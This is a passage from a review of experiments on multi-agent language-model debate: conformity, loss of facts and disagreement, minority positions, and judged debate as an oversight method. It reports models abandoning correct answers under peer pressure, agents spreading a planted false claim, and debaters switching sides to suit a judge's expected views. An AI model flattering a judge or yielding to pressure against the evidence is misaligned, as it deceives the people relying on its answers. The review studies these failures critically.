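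The 37% figure doesn't generalize across models or prompt wordings. On a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to "answer again" and 16.7% when told to "reconsider". On the original exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when alone and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 47.8%, when it could see peers' answers. Measuring conformity therefore requires a new baseline for each model and each wording.

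### How much of the change is persuasion?

Hao and colleagues tested whether the content of an argument matters. They picked 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, and had a single peer give it a wrong answer in each. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added text that resembled reasoning but didn't address the problem, and 87.0% when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument.

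DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted the wrong answer 20.0% of the time when it came alone, 11.8% when it came with the empty text, and 37.2% when it came with the plausible argument. Qwen3-Plus also adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with the plausible argument. So even bad arguments can sway these models more than a peer's answer alone. A debate in which agents respond to arguments could therefore pass the cause test and still lead the panel to a wrong answer.

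The explanation an agent writes after changing its mind is weak evidence of why it changed. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured which answer a model favoured before it began writing its reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B already favoured the new answer at that point in 65.4% of the cases where it changed its answer after a peer's message, compared with 22.3% of the cases where it changed its answer on reflection alone. The gap was similar for Gemma-4-E4B and smaller for Llama-3.1-8B.

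In many of the debates, the model made its decision before it wrote out its reasoning. That doesn't prove it was conforming, because it could have been persuaded by a good argument while reading the message. But a council that read the transcript would be wrong to assume that the dissenter changed its vote for the reasons it gave.

### Debates that made panels worse, and some that made them better

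*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) measured the accuracy of whole panels, using ten different three-agent combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Debate made the majority vote less accurate in all ten panels on common-sense questions and in seven on general exam questions, but more accurate in six on school mathematics. In the worst case, the accuracy of a panel of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on the exam questions.

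Agents in these panels generally went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. Telling them they would be rewarded for correct answers but not for agreeing didn't reliably help, and in many cases made things worse.

Wynn and colleagues didn't ask agents to answer again alone, so some of the damage may come from reconsideration rather than debate. Their result also seems to conflict with the finding that helpful adoption was more common than harmful adoption. This may be partly because the agents differed in how often their first answers were right. Only 37% of the first answers in Hao and colleagues' disputed cases were right, which left many errors to correct. A panel that starts out mostly right has more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

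The best results came from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave panels of agents puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and one may do either. The agents first guessed every character's role, then discussed the characters one at a time. The panels solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69% afterwards. For eight characters, the figures were 3% and 36%. The experiment didn't test agents working through the puzzles in steps on their own, so some of the improvement may have come from the steps rather than the debate.

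Wu and colleagues also found that stronger models resisted a mistaken majority better. When most of the panel was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one panel. Newer and stronger models may therefore conform less than most of those in this section, though even the better ones usually failed to reach the right answer when the majority was wrong. Logic puzzles also make it unusually easy for a dissenter to prove a point, since anyone can check whether a set of roles contradicts the characters' statements. An agent that puts the poorest first in the basic income debate can't prove its case that way.

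### When should a minority win?

If a panel still disagrees after a debate, the majority might be wrong. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates between GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions from six tests. After two rounds, the panel was still split two to one on 39.1% of the questions, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of those splits.

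He et al. found far more lasting disagreement than Shu did. They gave each agent a different role, told one agent to resist conformity, and made all of them state whether they had changed position and why. They didn't run the same panel without these instructions, so it isn't clear which instructions, if any, made the disagreement last.

A small statistical model was then trained to decide when to overturn the majority. It used 22 features of each debate, including how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter kept bringing up new arguments. It overturned 48 majorities and was right 39 times, which raised the panel's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, judging the same debates, overturned 164 and was right only 70 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Always siding with the dissenter would have lowered it by 19 points.

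The gain is small, and part of it depends on settings that He and colleagues tuned separately for each test. With the same settings for all six tests, the improvement was about 1.1 points. Still, the record of a debate contained some information about whether the dissenter was right that the final vote count omits. But the statistical model needed hundreds of past disagreements with known answers to extract that information, and nobody could build such a training set for basic income.

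### A debate that seemed to create disagreement

One experiment appears to show debate increasing disagreement, the opposite of premature consensus. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, had three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answer medical exam questions. The share of questions with no majority answer rose from 0.4% before debate to 15.2% after one round of standard debate. On a second set of questions with more answer options, it rose from 5.6% to 14.2%.

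They also tested a rule that required each agent to back every claim with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline, and to say whether it agreed with the others' claims. They told each agent not to change its answer just because others disagreed. After a debate under this rule, only 0.4% of the questions in each set had no majority answer.

Wang and Yang blame the standard debate's lack of structure. They argue that agents remove conflicting statements without replacing them with shared reasoning, and sometimes adopt each other's answers without the reasons behind them. But copying alone can't leave the agents without a majority. If two of three agents agree at the start, there are only two answers to copy, and three agents choosing between two answers always produce a majority. The majority can disappear only if an agent gives a new answer or no usable answer.

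The prompts may explain this. The standard debate prompt contained the responses of an agent's peers and an instruction to "provide your answer" in a set format, but it didn't repeat the earlier instruction to think step by step. An agent that answers quickly after reading two long responses might well make a new mistake. The grounding rule made agents work through the problem again and discouraged them from switching answers. Because the rule changed several things at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

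Wang and Yang report that the panel answered 84.2% of the 500 exam questions correctly after standard debate, which is 421 questions. If 76 questions had no majority and counted as wrong, the panel must have been right on 421 of the other 424. That is hard to believe, because its accuracy without debate was about 84%. Wang and Yang may have scored the 76 questions differently, or some of the 76 may have had a majority answer but no written reasoning for their software to analyse. In a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, only 2% of questions had no majority after standard debate.

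*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) also found that debate can reduce agreement. It compared debate with private self-correction in panels of ten identical agents. On difficult arithmetic, debate raised the average share of agents giving the most common answer from 73.0% to 83.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Ministral-3-8B, that share was lower after debate than after self-correction (42.3% versus 55.2%), as was the panel's accuracy (20.7% versus 48.3%).

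The Ministral agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading their peers' work, but they rarely switched to the most common answer. Arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers, so confused agents can end up with different ones. Their replies also averaged about 340 tokens against a limit of 350, so some may have hit the limit before reaching an answer. In both experiments, the extra disagreement looks more like confusion than like competent agents defending different views. Higher stance entropy after debate therefore doesn't prove that a method has protected reasonable disagreement.

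The grounding rule also affected the agents' reasoning, which bears on the reasons test. Wang and Yang compared the reasoning of agents that gave the same answer. Standard debate made it less similar and left out some steps that medical experts considered important. The rule made it much more similar and restored some of those steps. Among the 50 correct answers with the least similar reasoning on the exam questions, 23 had different but compatible lines of reasoning after standard debate, and none did under the rule.

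Wang and Yang treat those differences in reasoning as a serious failure. That may be right in medicine, if the agents are supposed to identify one mechanism. But two agents might support basic income for different reasons, one because it reaches people who never apply for benefits and the other because it is cheap to administer. A council would want to hear both reasons, since only the second no longer holds if administration turns out to be expensive. A rule that makes agents state their reasons would help the council, but it shouldn't also push them towards the same reasons.

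### Where the answer key stops helping

The same controls would work on the basic income panel, but researchers couldn't use them to determine whether "no" was worth preserving. An agent that had misread the budget and an agent that prioritized the poorest could both switch to yes after seeing four yes votes, and the experiment would record both changes the same way.

The experiments above used an answer key to determine which of the two had happened, but a key can be too strict. He and colleagues examined the nine cases in which their statistical model was scored as wrongly overturning a majority. In three of them, the question was ambiguous and both sides had given a reasonable answer, but the key accepted only one. The scoring therefore counted a defensible minority position as a mistake, which the accuracy figures alone would not show.

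## Experiments on moral, political and policy questions

Two studies from 2026 tested how discussion affects agents' answers to questions with no agreed correct answer, and their results seem to contradict each other. Wan and colleagues found that fewer facts and less disagreement remained after discussion, while Qian found that agents nearly always kept their initial answers. Wan's result suggests that the three agents opposed to a basic income would change their position, while Qian's suggests that they would keep it.

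### Discussions that lost facts and disagreement

Wan and colleagues collected 710 moral cases and 1,044 news cases. The moral cases came from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe something they have done and strangers judge whether they were wrong. The researchers chose posts that had divided readers and asked their agents, "Is the author wrong?" For the news cases, GPT-5 picked articles likely to cause controversy and wrote a yes-or-no question about each.

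GPT-5 also broke each background story into short factual statements, on average about 12 for a moral case and 16 for a news case. It marked more than half of them as critical, meaning that leaving one out could change how a reader judges the issue. The researchers gave each agent only some of the facts and told it which side to take. Each agent wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts. In each of three rounds, agents read other agents' posts and rewrote their own views in a single paragraph. They read everyone's posts in a full network, only their neighbours' posts in a chain, and only the posts of the agents directly above and below them in a tree.

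The table gives the percentage of critical facts that at least one agent still mentioned after the third round.

| Model | Moral, full | Moral, tree | Moral, chain | News, full | News, tree | News, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5 | 35.3 | 36.0 | 32.2 | 27.6 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7 | 77.4 | 77.5 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 70.2 | 70.9 |

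GPT-4.1 lost the most facts, just over 72%, on news in the tree and chain networks. Sparse networks did not protect facts here, unlike Zollman's, which kept an unpopular option under consideration for longer. With GPT-4.1, the sparse networks lost slightly fewer facts than the full network in the first round but more by the third. The shape of the network made little difference with the other two models.

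Most of the loss came from reading other agents' posts. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their views three times without seeing any peers' posts, they lost 19.2% of the critical news facts, compared with 67.8% in a full network. The set-up probably made the loss worse, because after the opening post an agent's prompt contained its last post and its peers' posts but not its original list of facts. Agents therefore could not recover a fact once it had dropped out of every post. GPT-4.1 also tends to be brief. Its summaries of 100 news articles averaged 87 words, compared with 133 for Qwen 3.5 and 146 for Gemini 3. A panel whose agents could still see the source documents might lose far less.

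The retained facts were more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 judged that the retained facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original story in 64.5% of moral cases and 58.4% of news cases. A panel discussing basic income might similarly retain the fact that people stayed in work during a trial but omit that the trial lasted only two years.

The reported losses for individual agents are even larger, at 60% to 85% of critical facts, but the measure exaggerates them. It divides the number of facts an agent kept by the total number it started with or now mentions, so its score falls when it picks up a fact from a peer. One agent started with six facts and ended with three, one of them from a peer. It kept two of its original six (33%) but scored two out of seven (28.6%). An agent that kept all six of its facts and picked up six more would score only 50%.

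On news, a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, while a panel of three GPT versions kept 35.7%. Most of that gain probably came from adding models that drop fewer facts, rather than from mixing models. In the full network, panels that used only one of the mixed panel's three models kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%, and their average of 56.2% was only 3.6 percentage points below the mixed panel's result.

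The researchers measured disagreement by stance entropy, which is 0.99 for a four-to-three split and 0 for a unanimous panel. Among GPT-4.1 agents, stance entropy fell steadily from round to round on both kinds of case and in all three networks. Agents told to be stubborn stayed much more divided but lost about as many facts as the others. A panel on basic income could therefore keep its four-to-three split but lose much of what the two sides were arguing about.

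The agents also ended up much less divided than people in real online discussions. For the moral cases, the comparison was bound to show more division among humans, because Wan and colleagues had picked posts that split human opinion. The forum's commenters also had no reason to settle on anything, whereas the agents revised their views three times. The gap shows that a unanimous panel would give the council a false picture of public opinion, but not that people would have stayed divided after the same three rounds.

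In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, network and type of case, the panel's final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave on its own. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that agents fall back on the model's prior leanings. However, the model had the full background when it answered alone, so some of the match may come from the panel and the model reading the same evidence in the same way. On a yes-or-no question, many answers would also match by chance.

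In another test, the researchers gave one agent a false story based on the news article and told it to argue against the rest of the panel. GPT-4.1 recognized all of these stories as false when it could read the whole article. But after a discussion among agents that each had part of the truth, 58.9% of the final outputs still contained the false claim. Discussion can evidently spread false claims as well as weaken reasonable minority views.

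### Committees that changed their tone but not their answers

Qian let agents choose their own answers. The 50 questions came from international opinion surveys and included whether Ukraine should join NATO and whether homosexuality is morally acceptable. Members of each committee answered alone and then replied to one another, for four turns in committees of two and five in committees of three. Some committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some used three different GPT-5.6 models, and others combined Terra with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. With each reply, a member reported how much it agreed with the message it was answering and which survey option it now favoured.

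Instructions to be friendly or hostile had a large effect on how much agreement committee members reported. With no instruction about tone, members still strongly agreed with 65% to 92% of the messages they received. Under hostile instructions, copies of one model mostly shifted to qualified agreement, while committees with models from different companies expressed qualified disagreement in about 40% of replies.

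Committee members switched options on only 4% to 5% of turns, and their last choice matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the committee. Qian then privately told one member to oppose whatever its partner had just said. The share of the partners' replies that expressed qualified disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the partners changed their answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% when no member had secret instructions.

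When members did switch, they had usually just conceded a point. In one exchange, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue" because a sexual orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that most people would take the question to be about whether same-sex relationships are legitimate, and that "morally acceptable" was the clearer answer. Terra agreed and switched. The two models had disagreed only about what the question meant, not about the ethics, so settling it did not erase a valuable difference of opinion.

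### What a similarity score or a vote count can hide

Reza (2025) reported in *The Social Laboratory* that agents drift towards consensus even when nobody asks them to. Two agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, debated 362 topics from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. One played an evidence-driven analyst and the other a values-focused ethicist. The average similarity between their final statements was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

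Software computes this score by turning each text into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and then comparing the lists. A score of 1 means that the lists point in exactly the same direction. A speech for a tax and a speech against it can score highly because both are about the tax. A debate about film critics that Reza describes as polarizing still ended at 0.770. In another, about abolishing the US airport security agency, the agents' stances already scored 0.715 after the first round. An average of 0.88 suggests that the agents came to write similar things, but it doesn't measure how many pairs agreed on an answer.

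Instructions also affected how close together the agents ended up. In a second experiment, on 100 topics, Reza told two agents running on gpt-oss-20B to be contrarian. With a neutral moderator, some pairs ended far apart and others close together. More pairs ended close together when the moderator was told to build consensus.

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) set up two panels of six AI agents to advise a group of English hospitals that had 32 ventilators for 58 patients. Each agent represented an ethical theory or a profession. Both panels included a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist, who judges policies by their results. One panel also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, while the other had a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges acts by whether they fulfil duties.

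The agents made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret on four policies. Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, but with different coalitions. The policy was to rank patients by their chance of survival, break ties with a lottery that favours health workers and people from deprived areas, and never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

| Agent | First panel | Second panel |
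|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery for ties | Lottery for ties |
| Nurse | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Consequentialist | Reassess and reallocate | Lottery for ties |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery for ties | Allocate once, no lottery |
| Replaced members | Both for the lottery | Legal adviser for the lottery, deontologist for allocating once |

Stance entropy is 0.92 for both panels because it ignores which policies received the votes. The policy of moving ventilators to patients with better chances had two supporters on the first panel and none on the second. A council that saw only the winning policy and the tally would not know that this option had serious support.

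The consequentialist's reasoning also changed, although the facts of the scenario were the same on both panels. On the first panel it estimated that moving ventilators would save six to nine more patients. On the second it put the benefit at less than 2% of survivors, and calculated that lost public trust, legal risk and staff leaving would outweigh it. The legal adviser may have prompted it to consider harms it had overlooked, but Zohny ran each panel only once, so the difference could also be chance.

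### Why one study found collapse and the other stability

The two main studies differ most clearly in who chose the agents' positions. Wan and colleagues assigned them, so many agents had to defend an answer that the model would not have picked. Wang and Koch (2026) show in *Beyond Sycophancy* that models can abandon such positions when challenged. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, recorded each model's answer on a seven-point scale, and then presented a different answer, in some trials as the model's own earlier one. Some models went along with it, but when the researchers then argued for the original answer, seven of the eight models kept the new one less than half the time.

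Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, also used dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", picking the 1,000 that had most divided the forum's commenters. Each model chose its own verdict and debated one other model for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas the GPT-4.1 agents with assigned stances moved closer together on the same kind of dilemma. The comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in their prompts, the number of peers and the facts each agent had, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that models give up an assigned position much more easily than one they chose.

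This firmness may come partly from having already answered. Qian found that Qwen3.8-27B had a 46% probability of choosing its initial option before it had stated an answer, and a 93% probability once that answer was in its prompt. In a similar result from Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT-4.1 and Claude gave the same first verdict on 66% of dilemmas when they answered separately, but on nearly 90% when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 could see its verdict. GPT-4.1, which almost never changed its verdict after giving one, readily followed Claude's when it had not yet answered. A panel whose agents answer one after another could therefore lose a disagreement before anyone records it.

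The studies also differed in how much their committees disagreed at the start. A committee that agrees throughout has perfectly stable answers but has preserved no disagreement. If a committee of two is divided on 10% of questions and one member gives in every time, all the disagreement disappears, but 95% of the members' final answers match their first ones. Qian's headline figure would look the same if this had happened. Qian does not report how many questions divided the committees at first, though the high rates of strong agreement suggest that it was a minority. For example, Terra and Inkling both began by completely disagreeing that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl.

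Qian's counts for committees of two imply that, after a partner pushed back, members switched options about 11% of the time when the models came from different companies and a little over 20% of the time in the other committees. Both rates are well above the overall rate of 4% to 5%, although most members still kept their position on any given turn.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen let agents choose their own answers, and most of the agents' initial disagreements still ended in consensus. GPT-4.1 and Claude initially disagreed on 34% of the dilemmas, and 72% of those disagreements ended in consensus. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini, the figures were 46% and 62%. These consensus rates may be inflated because each debate stopped as soon as both models gave the same verdict, so neither could change back. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six debates with Gemini, so at least 284 of the 290 agreements they reached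 after initially disagreeing were on GPT-4.1's first verdict. That would be fine if GPT-4.1 had better arguments in nearly all of those debates, but a model that rarely changes its verdict will win most of its debates regardless of how good its arguments are.

The number of opponents matters too. In another experiment, Wang and Koch had a model give its view and then read arguments from three peers. Five of the seven models tested became, on average, more confident in their initial answer even when two of the three peers opposed it. When all three peers opposed it, confidence in that answer fell below 50% in 41.5% of trials for these five models and in 91.5% for the two weaker ones. Qian's members answered one peer at a time, so they never faced a united group of that size. On the basic income panel, each of the three dissenters starts with two allies. If the same pattern held there, the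 dissenters would be fairly secure until two of them gave in, and the last would then be at real risk of giving in too.

Finally, the answer options affect what counts as a change. In one of Wan and colleagues' moral cases, a woman has repeatedly reminded her boyfriend to renew his passport before a holiday. She plans to say nothing more and to go without him if he misses the deadline. One agent first called her wrong and, after the first round, suggested one last reminder. By the third round it had decided she was not wrong, but it still slightly preferred one last reminder. The researchers counted this as a reversal because their software had to label every post yes or no, although the agent's advice on what to do had changed little.

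Survey options can hide changes of view in the same way, because an agent that can answer only yes or no can't show that it has moved part of the way. When Qwen3.8-27B kept disagreeing after a partner pushed back, its rating of its own earlier statement fell from 6.74 to 5.81 on a seven-point scale, but its chosen option almost always stayed the same. Wang and Koch also found that models respond more to views close to their own. An argument for a position one or two points away closed 30% to 50% of the gap, while an argument for one at least four points away closed 7% to 24%.

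So the two studies conflict less than they appear to. One assigned models opposing views that they did not hold, and the other found stable answers to questions on which the models probably mostly agreed from the start. The Reddit debates come closest to the council's situation because the models disagreed without being told to, and most of those disagreements ended within four rounds. Qian's models are newer and might keep their positions longer on questions that divided them.

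### How the studies fare on the five tests

| Study | Survival | Reasons | Cause | Openness | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Disagreement shrinks | Many critical facts disappear | Peers drive the loss of facts, but the cause of stance changes is unclear | Fails if a reader sees only the last posts | Hard, because specific details go first |
| Qian | Answers last, but initial disagreement is unknown | Members restate their reasons every turn | Opposition alone rarely changes an answer | No final report to assess | No final report to assess |
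| Reza | Unknown, because similar texts can take opposite sides | Not measured | The moderator's instructions have an effect | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zohny | Two policies keep support in each vote | Every vote comes with a justification | Unknown, with one run per panel | Passes | Passes in part |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Most disagreements end | Models that come to agree also cite more of the same values | Speaking order and stubbornness have an effect | A shared verdict hides the initial split | Not tested |

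Zohny's panels do best because the system keeps the whole debate, each agent's reasons for its vote and a one-page summary. A reader of the second debate could see that the legal adviser had ruled out moving ventilators because no English legal authority supported it, and would know to look again if the law changed. But the ballot offered only the original four policies, so the vote left out a compromise proposed by the nurse on the first panel, in which patients would keep a ventilator for a trial period of five to seven days.

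None of these studies fully passes the cause test. Wan and colleagues report what happened to facts, but not to stances, when agents revised alone, so some agents might have abandoned their assigned side without any discussion. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses a design that could also show whether agents that agree in public still agree in private. A group of agents discusses how morally acceptable a decision is and tries to reach a consensus. Each agent then scores the decision on the understanding that the others won't see its score. Other agents score the same decision without any discussion.

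A more basic problem with the survival test is that it needs an outside list of defensible positions, which none of the studies has. A split among Reddit commenters shows that people disagreed, but not that both sides had thought carefully about the case. For the news questions, GPT-5 decided which issues were controversial and which facts were critical, and human annotators agreed with its critical-fact labels only 77% of the time. Survey questions list possible answers, but nobody checked which of them a well-informed person could defend.

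One of Reza's debates began with a racist claim about the decline of Detroit. Both agents quickly moved away from it, and their final statements had a similarity of 0.993. In another debate, about abolishing the airport security agency, the similarity reached 1.000, which Reza calls an ideal consensus. Both debates count as successes by this measure. The Detroit claim deserved to disappear, but competent people could probably defend either keeping or abolishing the agency.

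## Debates decided by a judge

Judged debate removes one source of pressure on a panel because the debaters don't have to agree. They can hold opposite positions until the end, when a judge who took no part in the argument picks a winner. Whether a reasonable disagreement survives depends on how the judge decides and on what the debaters expect the judge to decide.

### How a weak judge can check a strong debater

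A person may be able to follow a proof they could never have found, but a capable enough AI system will produce answers with flaws too subtle for a person to spot. Irving and colleagues proposed having an equally capable system point out the flaws, letting the first system reply, and continuing until the two are arguing about something a person can check.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. The rules require Alice to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and she says 95 below 500 and 75 above. The other debater, Bob, knows the second figure is too high and challenges it. Alice has to split that half too, and Bob again picks a part that contains an error. After about ten splits they are arguing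 about a single number, perhaps 871, which Alice has to call prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 13, so Alice loses.

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, though they say that only experiments can show where this holds. Alice's first lie, for example, forced her to tell another at every step, while Bob only had to keep pointing out one of them. They also proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. Without an opponent, a judge who saw one system's answer and supporting proof could settle only problems in NP, a class that computer scientists believe is much smaller.

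The method works for primes because the totals for the parts add up to the total for the whole, and because the judge can check the answer to the last question. The holiday example also requires a judge who can rank any two destinations. Alice is then safe only if she opens with the best destination, because Bob can beat any other by naming a better one. If a council could rank basic income against targeted benefits in this way, it would have little need for a debate.

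### Two defensible answers and one winner

Suppose Alice argues for a basic income and Bob for larger targeted benefits, and they have agreed on all the facts. Out of 10, a basic income scores 8 for reaching people in need and 4 for how much it gives the poorest. Targeted benefits score 3 and 8. If the judge gives reach a weight of w and help for the poorest a weight of 1 − w, the totals are:

basic income = 8w + 4(1 − w)

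targeted benefits = 3w + 8(1 − w)

Basic income wins if w is above 4/9, or about 0.44. A judge who sets w at 0.4 would pick Bob and one who sets it at 0.5 would pick Alice, although neither debater has said anything false. The debaters can argue about the weight itself, but splitting that argument into smaller parts never produces a question like whether 871 is prime. The council learns from the verdict which side of 0.44 the judge's weight is on.

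The judge may not even see the disagreement, because in the original proposal the debaters choose their own opening answers and may choose the same one. Suppose the judges come from a pool in which 57% would favour basic income after a full debate. If both debaters open with the same answer, each wins half the time. The table gives a debater's chance of winning.

| | Opponent opens with basic income | Opponent opens with targeted benefits |
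|---|---|---|
| Open with basic income | 50% | 57% |
| Open with targeted benefits | 43% | 50% |

Arguing for basic income is the better opening whatever the opponent does. Two debaters trained to win would both learn to open with it, and neither would argue for targeted benefits. In peer debate, the minority tends to give way after it encounters the majority, but here both debaters would give way before the debate begins because they expect the judge to lean slightly toward basic income.

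The rules let a debater plead ignorance instead, but the opponent can defeat that plea by naming an advantage of one option that the judge thinks outweighs any advantage of the other. A judge with a firm weight of 0.5 will always find such an advantage, so the plea works only with a judge who already doubts that the two options can be compared. Irving and colleagues admit that they might not notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too rarely.

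Irving and colleagues' rules also let a debater win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, which keeps debates short. But the case for basic income, like most policy cases, combines several weak pieces of evidence and can survive the loss of one. They suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that a weak point counts against them only if they have overstated it. They add that people often find arguments that combine weak evidence hard to judge.

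### The same debate under different standards

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, tested what happens when only the judge's standard changes. Their system, CHAL, is for questions where a better argument could in principle defeat any position. Two agents debated whether free will exists. One was an empiricist, who wanted observable evidence, and the other was a supernaturalist, who believed in a non-physical soul. OpenAI's o4-mini played both agents and the judge. Each agent began with the same beliefs under every standard, and the agents held ten five-round debates under each one.

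In each exchange one agent challenges part of the other's position and the other replies. The judge gives both sides a score from 0 to 1 for logic and another for ethics, and combines them:

total = (weight on logic × logic score) + (weight on ethics × ethics score)

The side with the higher total wins the exchange if the gap is large enough. In these debates, a gap of 0.15 was enough. If the gap is too small, the verdict is "unresolved".

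In one exchange, the empiricist cited brain recordings that predicted people's decisions more than 90% of the time, and treated the remainder as measurement noise. The supernaturalist asked how anyone could know that it was noise and not real freedom. The judge gave the supernaturalist 0.6 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, and the empiricist 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics. They tied because the judge was weighting logic and ethics equally. With the same scores, the empiricist would have won under the setting that gave logic more weight, and the supernaturalist under the one that gave ethics more weight.

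| Judge's weights | Supernaturalist | Empiricist | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 0.60 | 0.80 | Empiricist wins |
| Half each | 0.55 | 0.55 | Unresolved |
| Ethics only | 0.50 | 0.30 | Supernaturalist wins |

The results of whole debates changed in a similar way. The agent with the better average result across its exchanges won the debate.

| Judge's weights | Debates won by empiricist | Debates won by supernaturalist | Unresolved exchanges |
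|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7.8% |
| Half each | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 73.2% |

The wins in the last row add up to eleven, presumably because one debate was a tie. The empiricist did even better under equal weights than under logic alone because most exchanges didn't involve ethics, so both agents got neutral ethics scores and logic usually decided the outcome.

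The ethical standard came from Kant, who treated people's freedom as the basis of morality. A judge applying it marked the empiricist down simply for denying free will. In one exchange about brain scans, judged only on ethics, it gave the supernaturalist 0.9 and the empiricist 0.1 without considering how good the evidence was. In another debate, where the standards had equal weight, the judge accepted that the empiricist had answered an objection but still ruled against the empiricist on ethical grounds.

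The reversal shows how much a judge's standard can affect the outcome. It doesn't show that both outcomes were defensible, because few philosophers would decide whether free will exists by asking which answer is more respectful. An ethical standard would be relevant to a debate about basic income, and two competent judges could apply different ones. The experiment used only one model and one topic, so the effect could be smaller with other models or topics.

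Giovannelli and Kent explain the jump in unresolved verdicts by saying that the agents argued mostly about logic and evidence, and a judge that considers only ethics can't assess most such arguments. The jump may therefore not mean that the judge recognized reasonable disagreement. "Unresolved" can mean that both sides argued well, that both argued badly, or that the judge's standard doesn't apply. A council would need to know which, and can't learn that from the label alone.

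The label also affected how much uncertainty was recorded. CHAL adds a note of uncertainty to an agent's beliefs after every unresolved challenge to them. Each agent began with three such notes and ended the ethics-only debates with 16 to 18, about twice as many as in the other settings. Many of these questions stayed open only because the judge had no way to rule on them. Under logic alone, the losing side, the supernaturalist, often dropped its claims about the soul and argued from neuroscience instead, until Giovannelli and Kent could no longer recognize its original philosophy. Someone who checked only whether a "supernaturalist" remained at the end would have missed this change.

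### Debaters who guess what the judge wants

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied debates about moral dilemmas and opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They first asked four models for their own answers and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. They then wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model, and the model read it before choosing which side to defend. For example, a model that put duty ahead of revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.

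The models often switched to the side they expected the judge to like, but they rarely left their own answer when they had no description of the judge. Nobody had trained them for this game, yet they made the choice that the table of opening answers predicts. The described judge was fictional. The real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to stay objective and played no character, so the experiment shows how debaters respond to a judge's supposed views but doesn't test how a biased judge rules.

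Even without a character, the judge was consistent. In one format it gave 24 verdicts on each question, with different models arguing each side and the order of the arguments swapped. On average, 84.5% of those verdicts favoured the same answer. If the judge had tossed a coin each time, the figure would have been about 58%. So the verdict depended much more on which answer a debater defended than on which model defended it.

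Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior view had a large role. That is plausible, but they never asked the judge for its view before the debates. The judge could also have been consistent because it kept choosing the clearly better answer. Some of the dilemmas had a fairly clear answer, and dropping the questions on which models wavered probably removed some of the harder ones.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own answer. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, since a debater who argues against its own view is in a sense lying. But the judge's training probably gave it many of the same leanings as the debaters. If so, the answer most of them preferred would win no matter which model defended it.

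In a separate comparison, GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model without being told which one matched the model's own view. It generally rated the arguments against the model's view as clearer and more relevant. The models therefore seem to have argued well for positions they didn't hold and lost anyway, whereas Mill worried that people would argue badly for positions they don't believe. GPT-5 wasn't the judge in the debates, so the two results may partly reflect different standards. Still, they are a reason not to treat a win as proof of a better argument.

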